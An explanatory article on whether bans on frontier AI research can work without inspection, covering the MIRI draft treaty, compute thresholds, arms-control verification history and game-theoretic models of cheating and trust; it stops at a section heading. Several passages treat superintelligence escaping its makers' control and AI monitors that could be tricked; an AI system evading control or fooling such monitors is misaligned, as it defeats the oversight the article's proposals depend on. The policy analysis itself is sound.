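# Treaty bans on AI research that cannot be inspected

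## What a research ban is, and why inspectors cannot see research

In arms control, a research ban is a promise between states not to do certain research and to stop anyone under their authority from doing it. Some researchers and politicians now propose such a ban for artificial intelligence (AI). They fear superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks, and want governments to halt work towards it until someone can show how to build it safely. Inspectors could check the part of the halt that concerns machines, because large computing sites are hard to hide and a treaty can give inspectors the right to enter them. Research is harder to inspect, because a few people with a few machines can do it and the product is knowledge.

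A treaty may allow research under supervision (controlled research) or forbid it (banned research); the term restricted research covers both. Verification means gathering and judging evidence, by any means, on whether a party keeps its promise. Inspection is verification by consent, in which one party gives another access to its sites, records or staff. States also watch each other without needing consent, using satellites, sensors and interception, which arms treaties call national technical means. An unverified ban gives the parties no agreed way to check whether anyone keeps it. The dispute is over whether such a ban would change what states, scientists and companies do.

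### Compute, data and algorithms

AI progress draws on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test or run an AI system. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Data is the text, images, computer code and, increasingly, practice tasks from which a system learns. Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it during training. Compute comes from chips, while most of the improvement in data and algorithms comes from research.

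A limit on compute therefore leaves two inputs unrestricted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the historical rate of algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year, so each year developers need a third of the operations they needed the year before to reach the same capability. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires supervision of runs above 10^22. After *n* years, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP takes 10^24 / 3^*n*. After four years that is about 1.2 × 10^22, and a few months later it falls below the supervision threshold. This calculation assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate under the cap. It might slow, because some methods prove useful only in large experiments, which the cap would prevent.

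Some advances are also much larger than the average. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A wholly different approach to AI might need so much less compute than current methods that a compute limit would do little to restrain it. Better data can raise capability too. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks such improvements would be hard for inspectors to detect and for treaty drafters to define. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), he argues that a lasting halt has to cover all three inputs.

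A treaty could instead lower the compute limit every year to keep pace. Scher and colleagues reject this because the limit would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers. They doubt anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They present the research ban as the lesser evil, though they grant that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

### Three ways for research to escape inspection

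The case for inspecting compute is that large collections of chips are hard to hide. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 AI chips that would have the same processing power. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the MIRI treaty, Scher (2025) pointed out that one H100 draws about as much electricity as an average home. A site with 50,000 of them therefore uses as much as a fair-sized town. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. New chips are easier to track than old ones because their supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent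 of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

Research has no such bottleneck. People often call it "unverifiable" as if that were one property, but three different obstacles hide behind the word.

**Some research leaves no physical trace that anyone could distinguish from harmless activity.** A researcher might think of a cheaper way to train a language model and try it on eight chips in a university office. Buying and powering those chips looks no different from what thousands of other buyers do for harmless purposes. About half of the innovations in two leading models needed no more equipment than this, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The resulting method may fit in a few lines of code or in one person's memory. A right to enter buildings is little help to inspectors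 who do not know which building to enter.

**Other research leaves a full record, but inspectors would struggle to get access to it.** A large AI company keeps its training code, its experiment logs and its staff's messages. A competent reader with access to all of them could probably tell whether the company had developed a new training method. The company will resist giving access because the code is among its most valuable secrets, and a government may resist on the company's behalf or because the work has military uses. Scher discusses a partial solution in which an AI system reads the code and reports only apparent violations, so that no foreign inspector sees the rest. Somebody would still have to prove that the system had read all the code every time and that nobody had tricked it. States may also fail to use the access rights a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets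 any party demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, which the other party has no right to refuse, but no party has ever demanded one.

**In some cases inspectors can watch the activity and still not know what it is for.** An AI model at a declared data centre might write software all day, some of it for a customer's accounting system and some for a better method of training the next model. Power draw and network traffic might show whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one (inference). They will rarely show more, and Scher expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to depend on finer distinctions. Inspectors could have software read what users ask and what the model answers, though a determined user can disguise a request. It can be just as hard to tell what a person's work is for. In his talk, Scher gave the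 example of a researcher who has left an AI company and says that his start-up is making a permitted product. AI is heavily dual-use, meaning that the same work serves permitted and forbidden ends. A gain in general capability improves the product but also increases the danger, and even an honest scientist may not be able to predict which end a given result will serve.

The remedy depends on which obstacle a treaty faces. If inspectors cannot get into a site, negotiators can bargain for access. If the difficulty is telling what the research is for, they can define the banned work more precisely, or ban a whole class of work, both harmful and harmless. These remedies do little when the research runs on eight chips in an office. Verification then has to rely on people who know about the work and report it, or on intelligence services.

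For now, researchers are the most promising target for monitoring. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for the most advanced AI, few enough for investigators to know who they are and interview many of them. Monitoring them may become less effective as AI companies try to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a much larger share of it within several years. Anyone who has such a system can copy it at will, and a small one runs on consumer hardware. However, close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of scientists.

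### How a treaty reaches a laboratory

A treaty directly binds only the states that join it, so a ban on research by a company such as OpenAI, or by a professor, needs national law. The state first promises not to do the research itself and to stop others from doing it. In the MIRI treaty's article on AI training, for example, the promise extends to "any entity within its jurisdiction". The legislature then passes a law that sets offences and penalties, and an agency enforces it.

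This is routine in other fields. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to implement it, and the Department of Commerce issued rules for firms. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act.

A law against research, unlike one against chemicals, can conflict with the freedom to speak and publish. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, a doctrine known as "born secret". The government relied on this doctrine in *United States v. Progressive*, but no higher court ruled on whether it was constitutional. *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s dispute over the publication of encryption code, also ended without a firm precedent.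 Scher considers the constitutional position still ambiguous. A government could therefore sign a research ban in good faith and later have part of it struck down by its own courts.

National law also has an obvious gap, which is that police rarely raid a project that their own government runs. This is one reason why it helps to ask who might break the ban. Scher distinguishes three kinds of violator:

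- Secret state projects. The people who run them are good at security and may have hidden data centres, and other governments may not know that the project exists.
- Known companies. Firms such as OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek are very good at AI, and they generally obey the law.
- Lone or poorly funded researchers. Some may act from conviction. They are likely to make slow progress, unless they hit on a new approach altogether.

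Inspectors know where to find a company, and access to its sites can show them much of what happens inside. With secret state projects and lone researchers, inspectors must first find them. A state can assemble chips, money and specialists, while a lone researcher has fewer resources and must also avoid the police of his own country. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for verification, especially if AI systems learn to do the research, because a violator would then need chips but hardly any experts.

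### The MIRI draft

One full draft shows what a ban on research would look like inside a larger treaty. MIRI, which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in human extinction, published it in November 2025. It is the agreement by Scher and colleagues from which the figures above come. An earlier template, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), put compute at its centre, as its title indicates; the MIRI draft sets a prohibition on research beside the limits on compute. It has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the daily work and adjust the limits. The main rules are these:

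| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and supervision; approved methods only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that already exists | Banned |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration, and monitoring at a declared site |
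| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Controlled or banned |

At the speed and efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s, the limit for an undeclared cluster, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A cluster just under that limit could therefore reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins, in roughly a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. The 10^24 ceiling is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a prominent Chinese model of the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low ceiling to leave a margin for algorithmic progress that happens despite the ban. They call their figures best guesses.

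To verify the research ban, the draft provides for interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and a national agency in each country. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles also lists challenge inspections. The rule on approved methods adds an indirect check, since a violator who wants to use a forbidden discovery in a large supervised run must show the code to inspectors, but this check does not cover a secret site. Scher, who helped write the draft, said in his talk that verification of the research ban was one of the draft's weak points, and he described the list of measures as a "kitchen sink approach". If those measures fail, the research ban is close to unverified.

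For now, the draft treaty is an illustration. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, warned that its writers were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the version they published under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. MIRI responds that political will often looks absent until a crisis or a shift in public opinion creates it.

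There have since been some moves to restrict AI, but they are still short of a treaty on research. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would outlaw superintelligence. In November 2026 President Trump announced that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Ten days later Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a post calling for slower AI development but describing a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

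Opponents of an unverified research ban argue that it would be worse than no ban, because those who honor it would stop their research while cheaters continued in secret. Defenders reply that a ban changes behavior even without inspection, since most scientists, firms and funders obey the law and a secret project always risks exposure. Others would limit computing power, which inspectors can see, and leave research unrestricted.

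## The case that an unchecked ban is worse than none

The critics' claim that an unverified ban could leave the world worse off than open competition rests on five premises.

Breaking the ban takes few resources and is hard to detect. Many new methods can be tested on a handful of chips, and a state that already owns computing sites for other purposes can equip a secret team without buying anything.

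The gain from cheating may be decisive. A state that falls behind in tanks can build more, but a state that leads in AI might use its systems to speed up its own research and pull further ahead every month. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) accepts that a large enough lead might be lasting and decisive but does not claim that it would be.

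An unchecked ban puts a state that obeys it at a disadvantage to one that cheats. The honest state closes laboratories, its specialists take other jobs and its companies give up products. The cheating state keeps its specialists in practice while its main rival makes no progress.

Suspicion can lead governments to break the ban even if none of them planned to cheat, because they cannot check whether the others are complying. The Soviet officials who ran a secret germ-weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention were convinced that the Americans had one too.

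The last premise is that once a ban has collapsed in public, legislators may refuse to ratify the next agreement, even one that inspectors could check.

### The cheating game

A simple game illustrates most of this argument. Two states have signed the ban, and each secretly decides whether to comply. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell gives the payoff to the choosing state.

| Its choice | The other side restrains | The other side researches |
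|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Research | 4 | 1 |

If the other side shows restraint, a state gets 4 by cheating and 3 by showing restraint too. If the other side cheats, the state gets 1 by cheating and 0 by showing restraint. Each state therefore gets 1 more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 each. If both showed restraint, they would get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty does not by itself change any number in the table.

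A penalty can change a state's incentives. If a state expects exposure with probability *p* and a penalty of size *P*, it will restrain itself only if *p* × *P* is greater than the gain from cheating, set here at 1. With a penalty of 5, the chance of exposure over the whole life of the secret project must be above 20 percent. A 5 percent risk each year adds up to about 23 percent over five years, which would be enough if the penalty still hurts when it comes late.

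The same table shows when a ban is worse than none for a state that keeps it. Without a ban, both sides do research and get 1 each. With a ban, the honest state gets 3 if the other side is honest too and 0 if the other side cheats. If *q* is the chance that the other side cheats, the honest state expects 3(1 − *q*). With these payoffs, it does worse than it would without a ban only when *q* exceeds two thirds.

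Critics would say that a payoff of zero greatly understates the harm to the deceived state. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 14 to the cheat and −10 to the state it deceived. If *q* is the chance of cheating, the honest state now expects 3 − 13*q*, and the ban becomes worse than none once *q* passes about 15 percent. The gain from cheating rises from 1 to 11, so a penalty of 5 would not deter it even if exposure were certain.

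Suspicion plays no part in either version, since cheating gains the same amount whatever the other side does. Suspicion matters when a state would lose more by being deceived than it could win by deceiving. If the payoff for being deceived in the original table falls from 0 to −2, and the expected penalty is 2, a state that trusts its rival will restrain, because cheating gains only 1, which is less than the penalty. A state that is sure its rival is cheating will cheat too, because doing so now gains 3. A state that is unsure will cheat if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be cheating, so a false rumour could be enough to make both governments cheat.

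### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspection would raise the chance of exposure, and yet governments often refuse it even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. The watcher offers better terms in their other disputes for as long as it detects no cheating. Without inspectors, such a deal can hold only if

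δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher's own intelligence services notice the attempt. *S* is what the two sides together save by having a deal, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment. The factor δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the most a cheat can lose, weighted by its chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. This is the same comparison as in the game above, except that the penalty is now losing the deal. The faster a state can arm and the more it would gain, the better the other side's intelligence has to be.

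The model makes deterrence look easier than it would be for AI research. It assumes that successful cheating always becomes known, because a new weapon wins concessions only from rivals who know about it. But a better training method might benefit its owner for years in secret.

When intelligence services cannot see enough, inspectors can reveal more. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation. Real inspectors also see where bases are and how well they are defended. A deal therefore requires enough access to reassure the watching state without endangering the inspected one. Sometimes no level of access does both, so there is no deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

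They test the theory on three periods.

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The visits it obstructed were almost all to presidential palaces or to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the invasion followed in 2003.
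- **The great powers between the world wars.** The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspection, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship that took years to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.
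- **The Cold War.** Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in the SALT I agreement after satellites had improved. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) did need inspectors, because those missiles moved about on launchers. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile plant that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

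The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is evidently a large one. But the theory explains why states do not sign a ban, not whether a ban does harm once they have signed it without inspection. Such a ban exposes no secrets, so states have nothing to fear from it. Its effect then depends on whether intelligence services, defectors and leaks are likely enough to expose violations, as they were for battleships.

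### Where AI research falls

Unlike the battleship, AI research is hard to recognise. Daley draws here on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who in 2023 classified weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, whether military and civilian versions are developed in the same way, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they will learn more secrets in the process if integration is high.

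Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on early space technology |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Mixed; states accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear plants |
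| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Many agreements, which states checked by intelligence or by narrow inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Almost no agreements |

The last group, which they call a "dead zone", consists of cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can end up there. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s satellites served shipping companies as well as armies. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times to ban such weapons. The only agreement in the group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

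AI research is heavily dual-use, and its methods are used in commercial software, intelligence analysis and weapons development, so an inspector who could read enough to judge compliance would also learn a great deal about other work. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail for these reasons, and suggest regulating how states behave rather than what they possess. Very large training runs are a partial exception. Daley places them between missile silos and biotechnology, because the site is visible even if its purpose is unclear.

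Five cases is a small sample, and the two authors had to use their own judgment to score each technology. AI is not among the 29 cases, so their view of it is a forecast. A technology's score can also change over time. Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets around 1970, when armies moved their missiles into silos while space agencies kept using open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make SALT I possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both explanations could be true, so there are two ways a ban on AI research might become easier to check. Monitoring could improve, or banned work could come to look different from permitted work. There is no sign that the second is happening in AI research.

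### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that better sensors and software may worsen the problem of verification, though people usually hope they will solve it. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. To check it, each side would need records of how the other uses its chips. From a series of these records, a good analyst could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable the country's computing sites are and how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis. AI makes these inferences easier, and each side can store the other's records until it has better AI.

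A government that fears espionage will hand over less data. Its rival is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first government more afraid. Better monitoring tools can restart the cycle, because a tool that finds more violations also exposes more secrets. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) derived several paradoxes from the way better verification changes the behaviour of both cheats and inspectors.

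In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that trust in a monitoring tool depends on "demonstrable control", which means that the inspected state can see what the tool collects and be sure that it collects nothing more. A fixed camera does well on this test, but a human inspector does worse because nobody can control where he looks or check what he remembers. AI does worst of the four technologies she examined, since governments keep their systems secret and even the owner often cannot explain how a system reached its result. She concludes that small satellites, which watch from outside the country, make agreements more likely, while AI makes them less likely.

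Daley proposes building monitoring channels that reveal only whether a state is complying, and letting the inspected state verify that they reveal nothing else. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government. His example also concerns training runs. Research would be harder to monitor this way, because the same few lines of code may be both the evidence of a violation and the trade secret.

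### How much verification is enough

The cycle that Daley describes is partly political, because someone has to decide how much doubt is tolerable, and that can't be measured with instruments. A 1985 book on verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, said that total certainty was unobtainable and that officials argue about the right standard within governments as well as between them. The book quoted the American arms control agency of the time, which called verification "the critical element of arms control", and a Soviet statement that warned against carrying it to "absurd lengths".

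American verification standards changed with the politics. In the SALT years officials asked for "adequate" verification and, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, argued that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reported that the Carter administration conceded some cheating under SALT II might escape notice, but maintained that it would discover any breach large enough to alter the nuclear balance in time to respond. In the 1980s the preferred word became "effective". Paul Nitze, who negotiated on the INF treaty, defined it as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. On paper, this is nearly the same as the Carter administration's standard.

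With so much room for judgment, people can use doubts about verification to defeat a treaty they oppose for other reasons. Gallagher, in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that both sides used technical arguments to promote the outcome they already wanted. Daley gives the example of exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock and might hide a nuclear test. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, supporters assumed it would be hard, and the physics allowed a range of answers. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but seismologists had not come up with either number.

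Even good evidence may leave room for such disputes. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* presents a model in which a better verification system gives more ambiguous results. Inspectors have more reason to trust a suspicious reading from a reliable instrument. But a state that knows the instrument is reliable is less likely to cheat, so inspectors also have more reason to look for an innocent explanation.

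Anyone who demands near certainty will therefore find every research ban inadequate. Under Nitze's test the answer is less clear, because a lead gained through secret research becomes militarily significant only when someone turns it into a working system. If that step needs a large training run, there may still be time to respond.

Critics also warn that an unverified ban gives the side that complies a false sense of security. That danger is smaller if governments say openly that they cannot check compliance. According to New Paradigms Forum, supporters of the Bush administration's proposal for an unverified ban on making nuclear explosive material likewise argued that it made its limits clear and still set a norm.

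### When the premises fail

The cheating game shows which facts would weaken the argument. To deter cheating, the chance of exposure must exceed the gain divided by the penalty:

| Gain from cheating | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 11 | No deterrence | No deterrence | 55% |

A large penalty can deter cheating even when detection is unlikely. If the penalty is more than 20 times the gain from cheating, a 5 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. But other states may not impose the penalty. Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, judges that responding effectively to violations is probably the weakest part of verification regimes. Enforcement would be even harder if cheating gave a state a decisive lead, because that state might be able to ignore whatever its rivals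 did.

A secret shared by several hundred people may leak, which would undermine the premise that cheating stays hidden. The absence of a leak can also reduce suspicion. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be cheating or honest, and sees a 60 percent chance that a secret programme would have leaked by now. If it has heard nothing, it should lower its estimate of cheating from 50 to about 29 percent. Governments do not always reason this way. In 2002, American analysts thought the lack of evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes was to be expected, because Iraq had hidden such programmes so well in the past.

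If a hidden team can invent methods but not try them at full scale, its lead may be small and brief. A state that obeys the ban then loses little if its rival cheats, and is unlikely to end up worse off than under open competition. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less under the higher limit.

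The critics' table leaves out the possibility that the extinction MIRI fears would kill the cheater too. A government that partly believes in this danger has less reason to cheat. If it sees a one-in-five chance that the research ends in a disaster worth −10 to everyone, then with the original payoffs, cheating on an honest rival has an expected value of 1.2, against 3 for restraint. The government would therefore hold back even without a penalty. If its rival is already cheating, however, the danger exists anyway, and joining in still has a slightly higher expected value than restraint. On these figures, the government restrains itself until it is about 69 percent sure that the other side is cheating. The ban then depends on shared belief in the danger, and the first table still applies to a government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated.

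The evidence that a broken ban ruins later agreements is mixed. After Iraq's past concealment was discovered, hardly anyone in Washington believed that it had later disarmed. But allegations that Moscow had violated SALT I did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from signing SALT II in 1979, although the US Senate never ratified it. In 1987 they signed the INF treaty, which had far more intrusive inspections than earlier agreements because distrust had led to stricter verification. A research ban could not recover in that way unless someone found a way to inspect research.

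## The case that a ban changes conduct without inspection

The cheating game treats each state as a single player that decides whether to do research. But most advanced AI research happens in companies. Defenders of a ban argue that because company employees have salaries and careers to protect, a law against the research would stop most of it even without foreign inspectors. They argue that governments would hold back too if they feared the technology enough. Few of these defenders would choose to do without inspection. MIRI's researchers built their draft treaty around verification, but some of their arguments would still hold if verification failed.

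### What researchers and firms would lose

Scher and colleagues write in their notes on the research ban, "Most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens." They suggest that governments start with funding and publication, and they expect any step that pushes the work outside accepted social norms to have a large effect.

The draft treaty forbids states to assist banned research, and it counts funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, and supplying controlled chips or tools as assistance. A company that wanted to continue the research would therefore need others, such as investors and a cloud provider, to break the law too. Each of them would have something to lose and could report the company. Selling the result would also be awkward, because customers and competitors would ask why the new model was so much better than the old one.

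A researcher who broke the ban would risk his job and perhaps prison, which Scher thinks is a plausible penalty. He would also lose much of the reward for the work, because scientists build careers on published results and publishing banned research would expose him. These incentives encourage obedience, but how far scientists and firms have actually obeyed such limits is a historical question.

Research also depends on other people's work. An AI researcher reads what others have tried, borrows their code and hires people they trained. Someone who breaks a ban loses most of this, and may spend months on an idea that another secret group has already found useless. This fits Scher's expectation that lone researchers would make slow progress. Lone researchers also can't afford the large experiments that show which promising ideas work. This part of the argument weakens as AI systems take over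 more of the research and a secret group needs fewer recruits.

A ban meant to postpone superintelligence can be useful even if some research continues. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, but they think even five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. The time would go to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A badly drafted ban could waste some of that time by blocking experiments on capable models, which make up much of alignment research.

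### Effort and speed

In June 2026, Scher estimated that under an agreement like MIRI's, total effort devoted to frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10 percent of its former level. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it is sensitive to how credible the enforcement is. He offers no data, and he works for an institute that wants the ban. The estimate also assumes the whole MIRI agreement, including its limits on chips. An unverified ban would presumably reduce effort by less, although national police and courts could still enforce it against companies and private researchers.

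A tenth of the effort does not necessarily mean a tenth of the progress. The remaining researchers may be the best ones, and large groups partly duplicate each other's work, but people who work in secret get less done. Suppose, for illustration, that speed varies with the square root of effort. A hundredfold saving in compute would take a banned training run below the MIRI draft's supervision threshold. At the historical rate, that saving takes about 4.2 years.

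| Remaining effort | Speed of research | Years to a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 32% | 13 |
| 1% | 10% | 42 |

If speed fell in proportion to effort instead, the last two figures would be about 42 and 420 years. Either way, the ban would delay progress considerably on average, but the average is a poor guide to single discoveries. One idea as large as the transformer would bring as much progress as almost six years of research at the speed in the middle row, and a small group might find it.

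### A game in which restraint pays

Fear of the police does not explain why a government would refrain from running a secret project of its own. Defenders therefore need a separate argument for governments, and it rests on the danger that the critics' table left out. If a state is afraid enough of losing control of what it builds, the payoffs change:

| Its choice | The other side restrains | The other side researches |
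|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Research | 3 | 1 |

Cheating on a rival that complies now gives 3, while joint restraint gives 4. Research is still the better choice if the other side is doing it too, so each state's choice depends on *q*, the probability it gives to the other side restraining. Restraint is worth 4*q* and research is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. The two are equal when *q* is one half, so a state does better to restrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In this game, the ban can work without punishing anyone, provided it makes each government believe that the other will probably comply.

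Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states are in this position, which they call a trust dilemma. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the winner gets a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this assumption also implies the race is dangerous for the United States, even if it wins. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army would endanger its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who commanded it could overthrow democracy at home.

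Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a race and 0 to restraining alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not fit the game they describe.) With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

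To hold back from research, a state needs a confidence of at least *L* / (*L* + *G*) that its rival will hold back too. Here *L* is what the state loses by holding back while its rival researches, compared with also researching, and *G* is what it gains when both hold back, compared with researching alone.

| Both restrain | Research alone | Both research | Restrain alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
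| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% (Katzke and Futerman) |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −10 | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | −8 | −10 | 67% |

The state in the third row fears domination by its rival above all, so it needs near certainty that the rival will comply, which an unverified ban can hardly give. In the last row, the race is almost as bad as domination, so the state has less to lose by trusting, but it still needs to be two-thirds sure. The threshold is therefore low only if a government fears the technology more than it fears its rival.

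Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a ban without inspection does not change conduct. The United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the US government considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. A ban would change that decision only if it lowered the perceived chance of Chinese success to below 10 percent.

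They doubt that promises can do this alone, because no realistic commitment outweighs a state's survival. They think verification could establish initial trust, which would grow as each side watched the other comply. They have in mind giant data centres that satellites can see, and they concede that more efficient algorithms would make control harder. A research ban leaves much less to watch. A government could pass criminal laws and close well-known laboratories, and other governments would notice. But a government that planned a secret project might take the same steps as cover.

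### How bad the danger has to look

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much a state must fear the technology before restraint serves its own interest. Two states each choose to pause or race. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone; if a pausing state wins, there is none. A state will join a pause that its rival keeps when

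*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *P* − 1

*C* is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all), and *s* is the 85 percent chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

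For two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. Below it, both race. Above about 8.9, according to a second formula in the paper, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, each pauses only if it expects the other to, so a ban that creates trust could matter there. The lower threshold falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage drops to 0.7, or if σ doubles to 0.2.

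An unequal race is harder to stop. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it will join a pause at almost any *C*. The trailing state will join only if *C* exceeds about 3.1, because its best hope of catching up is to race while the leader waits.

The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also assumes that both states have the same estimate of *C*. If only one government takes the danger seriously, a shared promise gives it very little evidence of what the other will do.

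### Whether governments see it this way

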